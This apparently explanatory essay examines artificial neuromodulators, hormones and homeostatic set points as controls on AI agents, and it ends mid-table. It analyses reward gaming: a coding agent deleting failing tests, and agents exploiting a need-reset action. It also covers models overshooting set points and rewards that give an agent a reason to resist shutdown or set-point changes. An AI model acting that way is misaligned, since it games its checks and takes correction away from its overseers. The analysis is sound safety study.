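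The rule for the inverse temperature, which does not come from the Kalman filter, makes the agent's behaviour depend on the units of reward. E is a variance, so it grows with the square of the rewards. If a designer counts rewards in cents instead of dollars, the difference between two options grows 100-fold but E grows 10,000-fold. In the familiar situation above, the difference becomes 100, E becomes 2,500 and β falls to 0.0004. The agent then picks the better option 51 per cent of the time instead of 98, although the task is the same. Dividing by the square root of E would solve the problem, but Lee and colleagues could not have learned this from findings about noradrenaline. They offer their formulas only as a first example.

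### Neuromodulators for continual learning

Recent work on artificial neuromodulators has focused on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Ordinary networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and after many tasks they may also become worse at learning anything new.

*Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reviews what neuromodulators might contribute to these capabilities and concludes that several of them usually act together on the same task, a "many-to-one" relationship. If so, giving each chemical its own setting is too simple, however well the settings are chosen.

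Designers still match neuromodulators to settings of a learning agent, but they disagree about which goes with which. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with four artificial neuromodulators, and *Position Paper* (2026) argues for adding a longer list of brain chemicals to neural networks.

| | Doya's 2002 proposal | *ZenBrain* | *Position Paper* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error | Exploration | Prediction error |
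| Serotonin | Discount factor | Patience in consolidating memories | Discount factor and decision thresholds |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature | Learning rate | Attention temperature |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | Share of attention given to new information | Attention temperature |

No chemical has the same job in all three columns, so the name alone is a poor guide to what the signal will do.

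A better case for borrowing comes from Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*. They wanted to prevent the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on old tasks when a new one begins. In the brain, bursts of noradrenaline briefly raise the gain of neurons, meaning how strongly they respond to their inputs. The researchers gave their network a gain g that multiplies its weights, the strengths of its connections, and updated it with the rule

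g ← dg + (1 − d)g₀ + kH

where g₀ is the resting gain, d sets how slowly the gain returns to it, and k sets the size of the burst. H is the entropy of the network's output, which is high when the network spreads its bets over many answers. A higher gain also makes the network learn in bigger steps. At g = 1.5, each step in the weights the network actually uses is 2.25 times as large.

On handwritten digits, with two new digits added at a time, the method and three standard training methods all ended with 99 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy differed during training. The lowest accuracy on each task, averaged over tasks, was 97.6 per cent with the gain bursts, 95.9 with plain gradient descent, 72.5 with momentum and 71.0 with Adam. On small colour photographs, the advantage over plain gradient descent was larger, at 79.5 against 68.7 per cent. On rotated digits, the two had almost identical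 stability gaps.

The most useful experiment applied the same entropy signal to the learning rate alone, adjusted to match the larger steps. The network learned new digits well but had the largest stability gap of the versions compared in that experiment. Changing the gain, an idea that came from neuroscience, therefore did something that changing the learning rate could not. The main tests used an idealised form of training in which the network keeps seeing data from all earlier tasks, so they do not show that gain bursts prevent catastrophic forgetting.

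*NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) borrows even less of the biology, naming no chemicals and leaving the assignments to training. A small controller network receives the current input and a summary of each neuron's recent activity, and sends four numbers to every neuron. One multiplies the neuron's current weights, another mixes in a slow-moving average of its past weights, and the other two change how the neuron responds to its input.

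In one test, Razavi Rohani and colleagues had networks memorise random labels for pictures, with new labels for each task. The network with the controller averaged 64.7 per cent accuracy, against 38.2 per cent for the best of the four rivals in their main comparison. Performance fell sharply when they removed the controller and let each neuron learn its own settings. Two alternative controllers that applied the same learned rule to every neuron reached 63 and 65 per cent, while one without a shared rule reached 48. Neuromodulation in general can fairly be described as a shared signal that acts on each neuron according to its state, and the ablations support that description here.

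The direction of the signal is again uncertain. The controller learned to shrink the multiplier on the current weights when the task changed, whereas Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues designed their multiplier to grow. The networks and tasks were different, so both may be right. But building "noradrenaline raises gain" into the controller would have forced it to do the opposite of what it learned.

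A more serious weakness for control is that some of these signals depend on the system's own uncertainty. The Doya-DaYu agent measures disagreement among its learners, and the gain bursts depend on the network's uncertainty about its answer. If every copy of the coding agent that learned to delete failing tests predicts that deletion works, E is low, so the agent changes its estimates slowly and chooses deletion almost every time. Its output also has low entropy, so the gain stays near its resting level.

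## Artificial hormones in robots and language models

An artificial hormone is a number that rises when something triggers it and falls afterwards. While it is high, it changes how strongly other parts of a system respond to their inputs. Roboticists were building such signals by 2003, and several groups have recently added them to systems based on language models.

### A leaky total that adjusts a gain

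A simple artificial hormone follows the rule

level(t) = 0.9 × level(t−1) + trigger(t)

At each step, the hormone level falls by a tenth and then rises by the value of the trigger. Starting from zero with a constant trigger of 1, it reaches about 6.5 after ten steps and settles at 10, where each step's loss equals its gain. If the trigger then stops, the level halves about every 6.6 steps.

The hormone level must also affect what the agent does. Suppose a coding agent gives every command a warning score and asks a person before running any command that scores above 5. The hormone level rises by 1 with each failed test, and the agent multiplies every score by 1 + 0.1 × level. At a level of 0, a command with a score of 3 runs without a question. After a long series of failures, the level is close to 10, so the score roughly doubles to 6 and the agent asks. Four steps after the failures stop,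 the level has fallen enough for the same command to run without a question again. A riskier command, with a score of 4, takes fourteen steps.

Apart from its biological name, the hormone is a leaky running total like the stress variable, but it adjusts a gain instead of blocking deletion outright. This makes the response more gradual. But if the agent gives the deletion of a vital folder a score of 0, no amount of hormone will make it ask before deleting it, because 0 multiplied by any gain is still 0.

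### Robots with glands

Neal and Timmis (2003), in *Timidity*, proposed an "artificial endocrine system" that acts on a robot's neural network. A later chapter, Neal and Timmis's *Once More Unto the Breach … Towards Artificial Homeostasis?*, sets out the equations. A gland adds up its inputs x and releases an amount of hormone

r = α Σ x

where α is the gland's release rate. The concentration c decays according to

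c(t+1) = βc(t)

Adding the released hormone at each step gives the leaky total above, with β in place of 0.9.

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the hormone version, the neuron also multiplies each weighted input by

C × S × M

for every hormone in the system. C is the hormone's concentration, S is how sensitive that connection is to it, and M is how well the hormone fits the receptor. Hormones and receptors are strings of bits, and M is 1/(1 + distance), so a perfect fit gives 1 and a single wrong bit gives 0.5. The first version allowed only perfect fits.

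Taken literally, the formula turns a weighted input of 1 into 3 when the concentration is 3, but into 0 when the concentration is 0. The input also becomes 0 if the connection has no sensitivity to one of the hormones, whereas a real cell without the right receptor ignores the hormone. Multiplying by 1 plus a hormone term, as the coding agent does, avoids both problems.

Neal and Timmis describe a test with a wheeled robot on a grey carpet with a black placard and a white one. One network had learned to drive the robot to the white placard and another to the black one. When white was visible, a gland released more of a hormone that strengthened the white-seeking network, and a second gland did the same for black. The robot went back and forth between the placards and paused for a few minutes on each. This worked only after the researchers made the glands store hormone before releasing it,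 because immediate release damped the changes too much.

They admit that standard programming could produce this cycle without much difficulty. Perhaps more usefully, both networks still behaved sensibly when the hormone was far above or below the fixed level used in training. This matters for any design that adjusts a gain, because the adjustment moves a network away from the conditions in which it learned.

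They planned to give the next robot a "tiredness" hormone, which would rise as the battery ran down and slow the motors. They also planned a "caution" hormone, which would rise near obstacles. It would make the robot's obstacle avoidance more sensitive and speed up its motors so that it could get away from the obstacle. An engineer who knew only the name "caution" would probably expect the hormone to slow the robot down.

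Later work made the hormone systems adapt. *An adaptive neuro-endocrine system for robotic systems* (Timmis, Neal and Thorniley) describes a version that learns links between sensor readings and actions while the robot runs, which helps it cope when sensors fail. In *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots* (Lones, Lewis and Cañamero, 2018), the concentration of a hormone changes the robot's receptors for it, imitating a process in animals through which experience with a hormone can affect how behaviour develops. A Koala robot tested in six environments developed different behaviours that let it exploit whichever one it was in.

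### Which endocrine features would add something

A single leaky total lacks several features of a real hormone system, and the most useful is probably receptors that differ between components. With such receptors, a level of 10 could double the coding agent's warning scores and halve the number of files it may change at once, without affecting its ability to read code. One number would then adjust the whole agent in a coordinated way, and an operator could watch or cap that number instead of a dozen separate settings.

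If an agent's receptors change with experience, as in the robot of Lones and colleagues, two agents with the same hormone level could behave differently because of their histories. An operator would therefore have to check the receptors as well as the level. If long exposure reduces sensitivity, an agent working on a project where tests fail all day would gradually stop responding to failures. Engineers could test that prediction before releasing the agent.

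Delayed feedback also produces behaviour that the simple rule cannot. Suppose the gland reduces its release as the level rises:

level(t) = 0.9 × level(t−1) + release(t)

release(t) = 1 − 0.2 × (an earlier level), but never below 0

If the gland responds to the hormone level from one step earlier, the level settles at about 3.3. With a 20-step delay, it climbs to 8.8, falls to 0.6 by step 48 and rises again to 7.0 by step 73. The agent would alternate between cautious and careless periods even though nothing around it had changed. An engineer who copies a hormone system's feedback therefore has to check its delays, even if the only aim is to hold the level near a target.

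Hormones can also affect one another. In Neal and Timmis's design, a gland may respond to another gland's hormone by releasing more or less of its own. Suppose a coding agent has a hormone that rises as a deadline approaches, and it suppresses another that rises with failed tests. An engineer who tested each hormone separately would find nothing wrong, but together they would make the agent least careful when a project was both late and failing. Testing gets harder as hormones are added, since six hormones with three levels each have 729 combinations.

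### S-AI: choosing agents and deciding when to stop

Said Slaoui designed the S-AI systems, one of which uses the hormone Alertine. S-AI stands for "Sparse Artificial Intelligence", which runs only the parts it needs for each task. *Bio-Inspired Hormonal Modulation and Adaptive Orchestration in S-AI-GPT* (Slaoui, 2025) describes a conversational version, in which a central program picks from 25 specialised agents, such as an EmpathyAgent and a HumorAgent, to answer each request. Hormones named after qualities such as urgency and empathy influence which agents it picks and how those agents write. For example, answers get shorter above a certain level of urgency.

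The hormones are priority signals that fade over time, and they are meant to improve tone and save computing power. The biology is loose even for an analogy, since at one point the article gives cortisol and adrenaline, which are hormones, as examples of glands. Slaoui leaves deployment to a later article.

The design also raises a control problem. One of the 25 agents, EthicalAgent, checks that answers are ethically acceptable, and another corrects errors. The central program activates agents selectively, partly according to the hormones. If this selection also applies to those two, an urgent request could get an answer that neither has checked. People who want to push a system into a mistake often claim to be in a hurry, so the hormones should not affect whether a safety check runs.

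*S-AI-Recursive* uses hormones more narrowly. The system improves an answer over repeated cycles, and two hormones help determine when it stops. "Clarifine" rises as the answer converges, and "Confusionin" stays high while the answer is uncertain. The system stops when the answer has almost stopped changing, Clarifine is high enough and Confusionin is low enough, or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of cycles.

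On mazes, the hormone rule cut the average from 20 cycles to 11.31 without reducing the number of mazes solved. But the comparison system always ran for 20 cycles, so almost any sensible stopping rule would have saved some. A rule that stops as soon as the answer settles is a better baseline. The hormone rule beat that baseline when the answer settled temporarily while uncertainty was still high, but not when the same kind of random noise affected all the signals. The benefit came from adding information about confidence, and the whole rule is to stop when the answer is stable and the system is confident.

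The system also solved recurring Sudoku puzzles in 2 cycles instead of 18.39 by starting from its stored record of earlier puzzles. This result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the hormones.

The most useful lesson for control comes from a mistake in an earlier version, which required Clarifine to reach 0.70. With the default settings, Clarifine always settled below that level, so Slaoui lowered the threshold to 0.50. The simple hormone has the same weakness, because with a constant trigger of 1 it will never pass a threshold of 12. An alarm with this fault would never go off, however many failures occurred, and an engineer might assume that nothing was wrong.

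### HELT: six hormones inside a language model

Reda and El-Metwally (2026), in *A Hormone-Inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer Language Models (HELT)*, put the hormones inside the model itself. They used T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its encoder turns the user's message into activations, and its decoder writes a reply from them. Between the two, they added a block that computes six values between 0 and 1 and names them after dopamine, serotonin, cortisol, oxytocin, adrenaline and endorphins. A small network turns these values into a longer list of numbers, e, and the block replaces the activations H with

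H × (1 + αe)

Every number in e lies between −1 and 1, and α can't exceed 0.5, so the block can change any activation by at most half. In training, α settled between 0.2 and 0.3.

This is a real mechanism that acts on the whole message at once, but it lacks the slow decay that distinguishes a hormone from an ordinary signal. The model processes each message independently, so its hormone levels reset each time. Reda and El-Metwally suggest a leaky average as future work.

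They trained the model on 150 dialogues they had written themselves, each labelled with one of five tones. Each tone came with fixed hormone levels for the model to predict:

| Tone | Dopamine | Endorphins | Serotonin | Cortisol | Oxytocin | Adrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rude | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
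| Sad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Excited | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Dopamine and endorphins have the same target for every tone, and serotonin's target is always within 0.10 of theirs. The six hormones therefore amount to about four distinct signals, and together they only encode which of five labels a dialogue has. Reda and El-Metwally cite as evidence of biological plausibility that the cortisol part of the model came to focus on hostile words and punctuation, but they had trained that part to give high values for rude messages. Swapping the names "cortisol" and "dopamine" throughout the code would have produced an identical trained model.

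Of the model's hormone predictions, 85.5 per cent fell within 0.15 of the target. This figure may be too high, because the researchers expanded the 150 dialogues tenfold before dividing them into training and validation sets. Unless they kept all versions of each dialogue together, the training set contained another version of nearly every dialogue in the validation set.

Raters also compared the hormone model's replies to 50 messages with those of ordinary T5, and preferred the hormone model's 77 per cent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the hormone model 4.12 for emotional appropriateness and 3.98 for empathy, against 2.73 and 2.45 for ordinary T5. Fluency was almost the same for both.

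The effect on tone is therefore large, but ordinary T5 is not a matched baseline. A fairer comparison would train T5 on the same dialogues with a simple tone label in place of the hormones. One ablation partly addresses this. When Reda and El-Metwally broke the training connection between the hormone block and the rest of the network, raters preferred the model only 31 per cent of the time, so training on emotional dialogues was not enough alone. However, a badly trained block still alters the activations, which could make a model worse than one with no block.

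Another ablation kept only dopamine, cortisol and oxytocin, and preference fell from 77 to 65 per cent. The researchers conclude that all six hormones are essential, but the loss of adrenaline may explain most of the drop. In their table, friendly and excited messages have the same dopamine and cortisol targets and differ by only 0.20 in oxytocin, so without adrenaline the model has little basis for distinguishing them. If this is right, adding adrenaline back should reverse most of the drop, and adding serotonin and endorphins should make little difference.

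The results are discouraging for control. An insult raises the model's cortisol to 0.94, and one of its replies was "EXCUSE ME?! Don't yell at me!" A rude user can make the model hostile, which Reda and El-Metwally warn could escalate a conflict. They recommend separate filters for harmful messages and replies. The block's design limits how far it can change an activation, but that doesn't limit what the model writes. A change well within the limit turned a polite reply into an angry one.

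### Hormonal cycles in a system prompt

A designer can also leave the model unchanged and describe the hormones in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Levinson and Agostino (2025), in *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars*, simulated daily and menstrual cycles this way. They used periodic functions with added noise to set the levels of hormones such as oestrogen, testosterone and cortisol, then turned these levels into prompts with a matching emotional tone. They hoped hormonal states would help a model focus on what is relevant, as emotions seem to do in people.

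Prompts for the menstrual phase contained the largest share of sad words and prompts for ovulation the largest share of happy ones, and these differences were statistically significant. But this analysis covered the prompts, not the models' answers. Since Levinson and Agostino designed each prompt to convey an emotional tone, the result mainly confirms that their prompt design worked. The links with individual hormones were also very weak. The correlation between cortisol and sad words was 0.081, so cortisol accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in sad words.

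Levinson and Agostino gave a range of models questions from four standard benchmarks, using a menstrual prompt, a daily-cycle prompt or the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Another language model scored the answers. Scores appeared to be highest in the morning and lowest at night, and often peaked at middling hormone levels, but none of these trends was statistically significant. All had p-values above 0.11, so if the hormones had no effect, differences at least this large would still arise by chance more than a tenth of the time. Levinson and Agostino nevertheless see a "small but measurable" influence because the trends went in the same direction in different settings, although chance remains a good explanation.

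In the reported results, the hormone prompts consistently beat the neutral one on two of the benchmarks. But the neutral prompt is a single plain sentence, while the hormone prompts also set a scene, such as a visit to a hardware store in Argentina. The advantage could therefore come from the extra length, the scene or the mood. Ruling this out would require baseline prompts of the same length, with the same kind of scene and mood but no hormonal cycle behind them. The weakest models were also the most easily disturbed, and Llama 3.2 consistently did worse with the hormone prompts. None of the benchmarks tested control, such as whether a prompt made a model more careful with a risky action.

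### The hormone or the word?

Levinson and Agostino found that prompts for the luteal phase, between ovulation and menstruation, stood out for words such as "fatigue" and "tired". They say this directly reflects a common cultural stereotype, and part of their aim was to study such biases. The finding also points to a general problem with hormones in prompts, because language models have learned from a huge amount of text about hormones by novelists and advertisers as well as endocrinologists. A model told that its oestrogen is low can write what people usually write about low oestrogen, even if nothing in the model works like a hormone. TU Dresden (2026) makes a similar point about research that simulates emotional states in language models, noting that the models' responses rest on patterns learned from training data.

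Removing the hormone names can separate the two explanations. One set of prompts could give the model's cortisol as 0.9, and another could give its "variable K" as 0.9. If the effect disappears with the second set, it came from the word "cortisol". HELT's effect would remain, because its numbers act on the activations whatever they are called. A third set could describe the mood without mentioning hormones. If "you are tense" works as well as "your cortisol is high", mentioning the hormone adds nothing. Both phrases might simply activate the emotion representations that models develop without anyone designing them.

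Another test could use cases where popular belief and physiology disagree. For example, animals' choices become more flexible in the later phase of the stress response, so a prompt could say that the model's cortisol peaked an hour ago. If the model still writes as if panicked, it is following the popular picture of a "stress hormone". If it becomes more flexible, it might have learned the research from its training data, so this result alone would not establish a mechanism.

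*Modeling Human Behavior with Large Language Models through Theory of Mind* (Braga, Ciorbă and Cojuhari, 2025) has the same problem. It describes a philosophical debate between language-model agents based on Socrates, Plato, Aristotle and Kant. The agents had artificial endocrine systems as well as cognitive biases and thinking strategies, and they displayed distinct reasoning styles. But a language model can imitate these philosophers without artificial hormones. To find out what the hormones contributed, researchers would have to remove them and keep the biases, strategies and characters.

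Braga and colleagues also report "artificial psychopathologies", in which agents' behaviour resembled paranoia, depression or narcissism. If the hormones caused this behaviour, it would be a serious warning about using them for control. The paranoia, for example, should then grow as the relevant hormone rises, fade as fast as the hormone decays, and still appear when the hormone has a meaningless name. If it appears only when the agent reads that its stress hormones are high, the agent may just be playing a stressed character.

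An engineer who wants a coding agent to ask before deleting files can say so in the prompt. If the engineer instead tells the agent that its cortisol is high, the agent also draws on other writing about stress, including stories in which someone panics and deletes the wrong thing.

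## Set points and satiation as a brake on maximisation

Hormones such as insulin help the body keep blood sugar near a set point, a target level, by correcting it when it is too high or too low. Most reinforcement learning agents have no such target. An agent that earns 1 point per paperclip gains as much from the millionth as from the first, so it never has a reason to stop. In a well-known thought experiment, a powerful agent of this kind turns the whole world into paperclips.

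An agent with a set point of 100 paperclips would gain nothing from the 101st. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) argues that AI agents should have several goals of this kind. A limited goal gives an agent less reason to take extreme actions, and an agent with several goals can't succeed by pursuing one and neglecting the rest.

### Reward as a return to the set point

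Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how an animal could learn from set points. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance. For a single quantity h with set point h*, and an outcome that changes h by k, the simplest version is

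D(h) = |h* − h|

reward = D(h) − D(h + k)

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and a unit of food adds 2:

| Energy before eating | Distance before | Distance after | Reward | Reward if distances are squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −12 |

The same food is rewarding when the animal's internal level is 6, neutral at 9 and punishing at 10. If reward is calculated from unsquared distances to the set point, a very hungry animal gains no more from the food than a slightly hungry one. Squaring the distances makes the food more rewarding to the hungrier animal.

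Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if the discount factor γ is below 1, the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation from the set point. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the start and end points. Energy that goes straight from 6 to 10 brings a reward of 4. If it first falls to 1 and then rises to 10, the rewards are −5 and 9, which also total 4. At γ = 0.9 the second reward counts for only 8.1, so the dangerous detour totals 3.1 instead of 4 and the agent avoids it.

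The theory explains how animals learn to correct a deviation before it happens, which a simple thermostat model cannot. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when a cue came before each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same anticipatory response. A coding agent that learned in this way could slow down before trouble started.

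Keramati and Gutkin also simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point with no information about which actions were good. Over 1,500 steps, none of the 100,000 agents went further than 61 units from the set point. But each action moved an agent by only one unit, so it could learn from a small mistake and step back, whereas a coding agent can delete a database without making a smaller mistake first.

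### When one need crowds out another

The general formula for drive covers several needs:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over the needs i. If n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the formula reproduces several facts about animals, including that a strong need makes satisfying other needs less rewarding. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

This is a bad property to copy into an agent that has caution as one of its needs, because it would make the agent careless under pressure. With n = 4 and m = 2, the version that matches animals better, restoring caution from 2 units below its set point brings a reward of 4 if everything else is on target. If the agent is also 6 units behind on a deadline, that reward falls to 0.22. With n = 2 and m = 1, which adds up the squared distances from the set points, the reward is 4 in both cases.

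### BioBlue: language models with set points

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, can follow set points described to them. Each task ran 10 times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current levels and its reward, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
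| Keep one quantity near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Build up two totals, each with diminishing returns | Both models tended to build up one and neglect the other |

In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second, which finished 227 units above its target of 100. In another run, it raised its consumption by about 5 units at a time until it reached 325 units in a step, and the quantity ended 10,978 above target. In the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its choices fairly evenly at first but put everything into the first total from step 11. A hint about balancing the two totals improved performance but did not prevent every failure. Pihlakas and colleagues report that models usually did not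 recover once they began to fail.

These runs show that a model can understand a set point and still go far past it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall scores for how often this happens, but they published the data from all their runs, so other researchers could count the failures. The models were also small and from 2024, and today's agents often finish far longer and harder tasks.

The cause is uncertain too. The models may have copied the pattern of their own recent replies, or they may have learned in training to add up goals in a way that favours pursuing just one. The tasks did not require the message history, so researchers could rerun the tests without it. If the runaway consumption stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

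None of this tests Keramati and Gutkin's theory, because nobody trained the models on a homeostatic reward. An engineer who only needs to keep two quantities near their targets is safer using a short program than a language model. The program only has to add whatever is missing and wait when there is too much.

### Limits from dose-response curves

Hormesis is a pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. In an analysis of 12 observational studies, for example, people who drank up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day had a lower risk of depression, and those who drank more had a higher risk. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating each action that an AI repeats as a dose.

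They start from a theory of emotion in which an action produces a short pleasant response followed by a longer, weaker unpleasant one. If the actions come too close together, the unpleasant responses build up. With their settings, the benefit of repeating an action f times a minute indefinitely is

(f/0.02)² / (1 + (f/0.02)²) − 3(f/0.004)² / (E² + (f/0.004)²)

The first term is the pleasant response and the second is the unpleasant response, which weakens as E increases. The benefit is greatest at a rate called the "hormetic apex" and falls to zero at a rate called the "hormetic limit".

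Henry and colleagues imagined an AI making paperclips for a ten-person office that needs about one an hour. They adjusted E until the apex was 0.015 paperclips a minute, which put the limit at about 0.025, or 1.5 an hour. For an office that needs occasional batches of five, they adjusted E again and got a limit of about 12 per batch.

The article gives E as 9.2 for the hourly case and 12.4 for the batches, but its formula produces the reported hourly figures when E is 12.4. At 9.2, the limit is about 0.5 paperclips an hour, which is less than the office needs. Henry and colleagues may have swapped the two values, but the method is still fragile, because reducing E by a quarter lowers the limit by about two thirds.

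The simulation shows that a curve can reproduce a limit that people have already chosen. It included no AI agent, so it could not show whether one would obey the limit or find a way around it. In the full proposal, an agent suggests settings for a new action based on similar behaviours in a database, and asks a person only if it finds none. An agent that had reached its limit for paperclips might therefore start making staples under a new limit. Henry and colleagues also warn that some combinations of settings produce curves with no limit.

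Programmers already use rate limiters, which allow a certain number of actions and restore the allowance over time. A rate limiter set to 1.5 paperclips an hour does the same job as a satiation signal, and anyone can read the limit. Neither method helps much when a single action does the damage, as when a coding agent deletes the wrong folder on its first attempt.

### A limited goal can still justify unlimited effort

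An agent with a set point is still a maximiser. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes homeostatic regulation as maximising the expected value of a function that is highest at the set point. The agent has no reason to overshoot the set point, but it may have a reason to keep making sure it stays there.

Suppose an agent has to keep exactly 100 boxes in a warehouse, and its loss is the squared distance from 100. There is a 1 per cent chance that thieves will take everything, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The agent can take precautions, each of which reduces the chance of theft tenfold:

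| Precaution | Chance of theft afterwards | Expected loss afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.1% | 10 | 90 |
| Guard | 0.01% | 1 | 9 |
| Cameras | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gain from each further precaution shrinks but never reaches zero, so an agent with no penalty for acting would keep adding precautions forever. If it loses 5 points for each precaution, it adds the fence and the guard and then stops. The penalty limits its effort, but the set point still helps, because an agent that earned 10 points for every extra box would accept the 5-point penalty each time and never stop.

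Squaring the distance makes the agent take more precautions, because it gives a rare, total loss much more weight. Without squaring, the fence would be worth only 0.9, and the agent would not buy it. Keramati and Gutkin count this aversion to risk as a strength of their theory, since a severe deviation can kill an animal. The same aversion could lead a powerful AI agent to go to extremes to prevent unlikely losses.

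Penalising only the agent's own actions is also not enough, because the agent could write a second program to guard the boxes without penalty. The designer would have to penalise what the agent's helpers do as well.

### Satisfying the signal without doing the task

Animals can satisfy a drive without meeting the need behind it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food partly by taste before they digest it, which would explain why they like saccharin even though it has no calories. An artificial agent may be able to satisfy a drive more directly if it can change the variable that represents its need.

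*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a simple computer game. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Its drive was the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75. The reward was the fall in drive, so the agent could earn at most 0.75 from satisfying its needs, however long it played.

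In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. An agent that used it and ignored the task could earn at most 0.75. The best strategy Metoyer found was to reset once or twice and also solve the task, which earned at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts checked. Yet the agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

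The agents therefore failed even though the reward favoured solving the task. They played almost at random but used the reset often enough to collect 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the frequent small rewards from resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Arguments about which behaviour a bounded reward favours can't rule out this kind of failure.

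Charging for the reset solved the problem in the first game:

| Reward | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset available | 20 of 20 |
| Free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too small and predicted only 3 successes. The result is encouraging, but engineers can only penalise shortcuts they know about.

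The biological features contributed little to the agents' success. Agents first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps when their needs grew back over time, as hunger does, and about 283,000 when the needs did not grow back, although the difference could be chance. All 20 agents also solved the task with a plain reward given once for each useful event.

Limiting the reward prevented exploitation under one training method but not another. When agents received a fixed bonus for every event, including repeats, all 20 exploited it, picking up objects about 297 times per game. No agent did this with the homeostatic reward under the same training method. Under a second common method, however, 18 of 20 agents with fast-growing needs kept picking up and dropping the key, even though this earned them less than solving the task.

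### Who chooses the set point?

Keramati and Gutkin leave the set point and the shape of the drive in animals to evolution. In an AI system, a designer has to choose both, and regulating a variable well is no use if it is the wrong variable. For example, a coding agent with a set point of zero failing tests could reach it by deleting the tests that fail. The set point limits the damage, because once the agent reaches it, it has no reason to delete more tests or write thousands of trivial ones that pass.

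Changing the set point later may also be difficult. If the warehouse owner decides that 50 boxes are enough, the agent's current reward would still penalise that number as a shortfall of 50. An agent that understood this would have a reason to prevent the change unless its designer had removed that incentive.

### A reason to stay switched on

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that regulate their own condition and are made partly from soft, easily damaged materials. Such machines would have a stake in what they did, but they would also seem to have a reason to avoid being switched off, which is a problem for anyone who needs to stop them.

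Whether a set point has this effect depends on how the designer turns it into a reward. Take an agent that is at its set point, has a discount factor of 0.99 and receives no further reward after shutdown:

| Reward | Value of staying on | Value of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The reduction in distance from the set point | At most 0 | 0 |
| 1 point for each step spent in range | 100 | 0 |
| Minus the distance at each step, if usually 1 unit away | −100 | 0 |

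All three agents have the same set point, but their incentives to stay on differ. With the first reward, Keramati and Gutkin's, the agent has nothing to gain by staying on. With the second it has a strong reason to resist shutdown, and with the third it has a reason to seek it.

The designer also has to decide what counts as the agent's state after shutdown. If the battery's set point is 60 and shutdown counts as a charge of zero, even the first reward penalises shutdown by 60 points. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) goes further and judges an agent's reward by whether the agent survives. In its simulation, the battery's contribution to the chance of surviving the next step is 100 per cent at a charge of 60 but 41 per cent at 30 or 90. A designer who follows this approach makes self-preservation the agent's goal.

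An engineer can avoid some of this by treating shutdown as neutral and leaving the agent's own condition out of its goals. That may not be enough, because the warehouse agent has no needs of its own but still can't replace stolen boxes while it is off. With Keramati and Gutkin's reward and neutral shutdown, an agent 5 units from its set point can gain at most 5 by staying on. It should therefore resist shutdown most when furthest from its set point and stop resisting once it gets there. This prediction is worth testing in a trained agent, because Metoyer's results show that agents don't always learn what their reward favours.

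### Capped and concave rewards

Engineers can limit a goal without any biology. A capped reward stops growing at a certain level, and a concave reward grows more and more slowly. They differ from a set point in what one more paperclip is worth:

| Reward for x paperclips | Next one after 50 | Next one after 100 | Next one after 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
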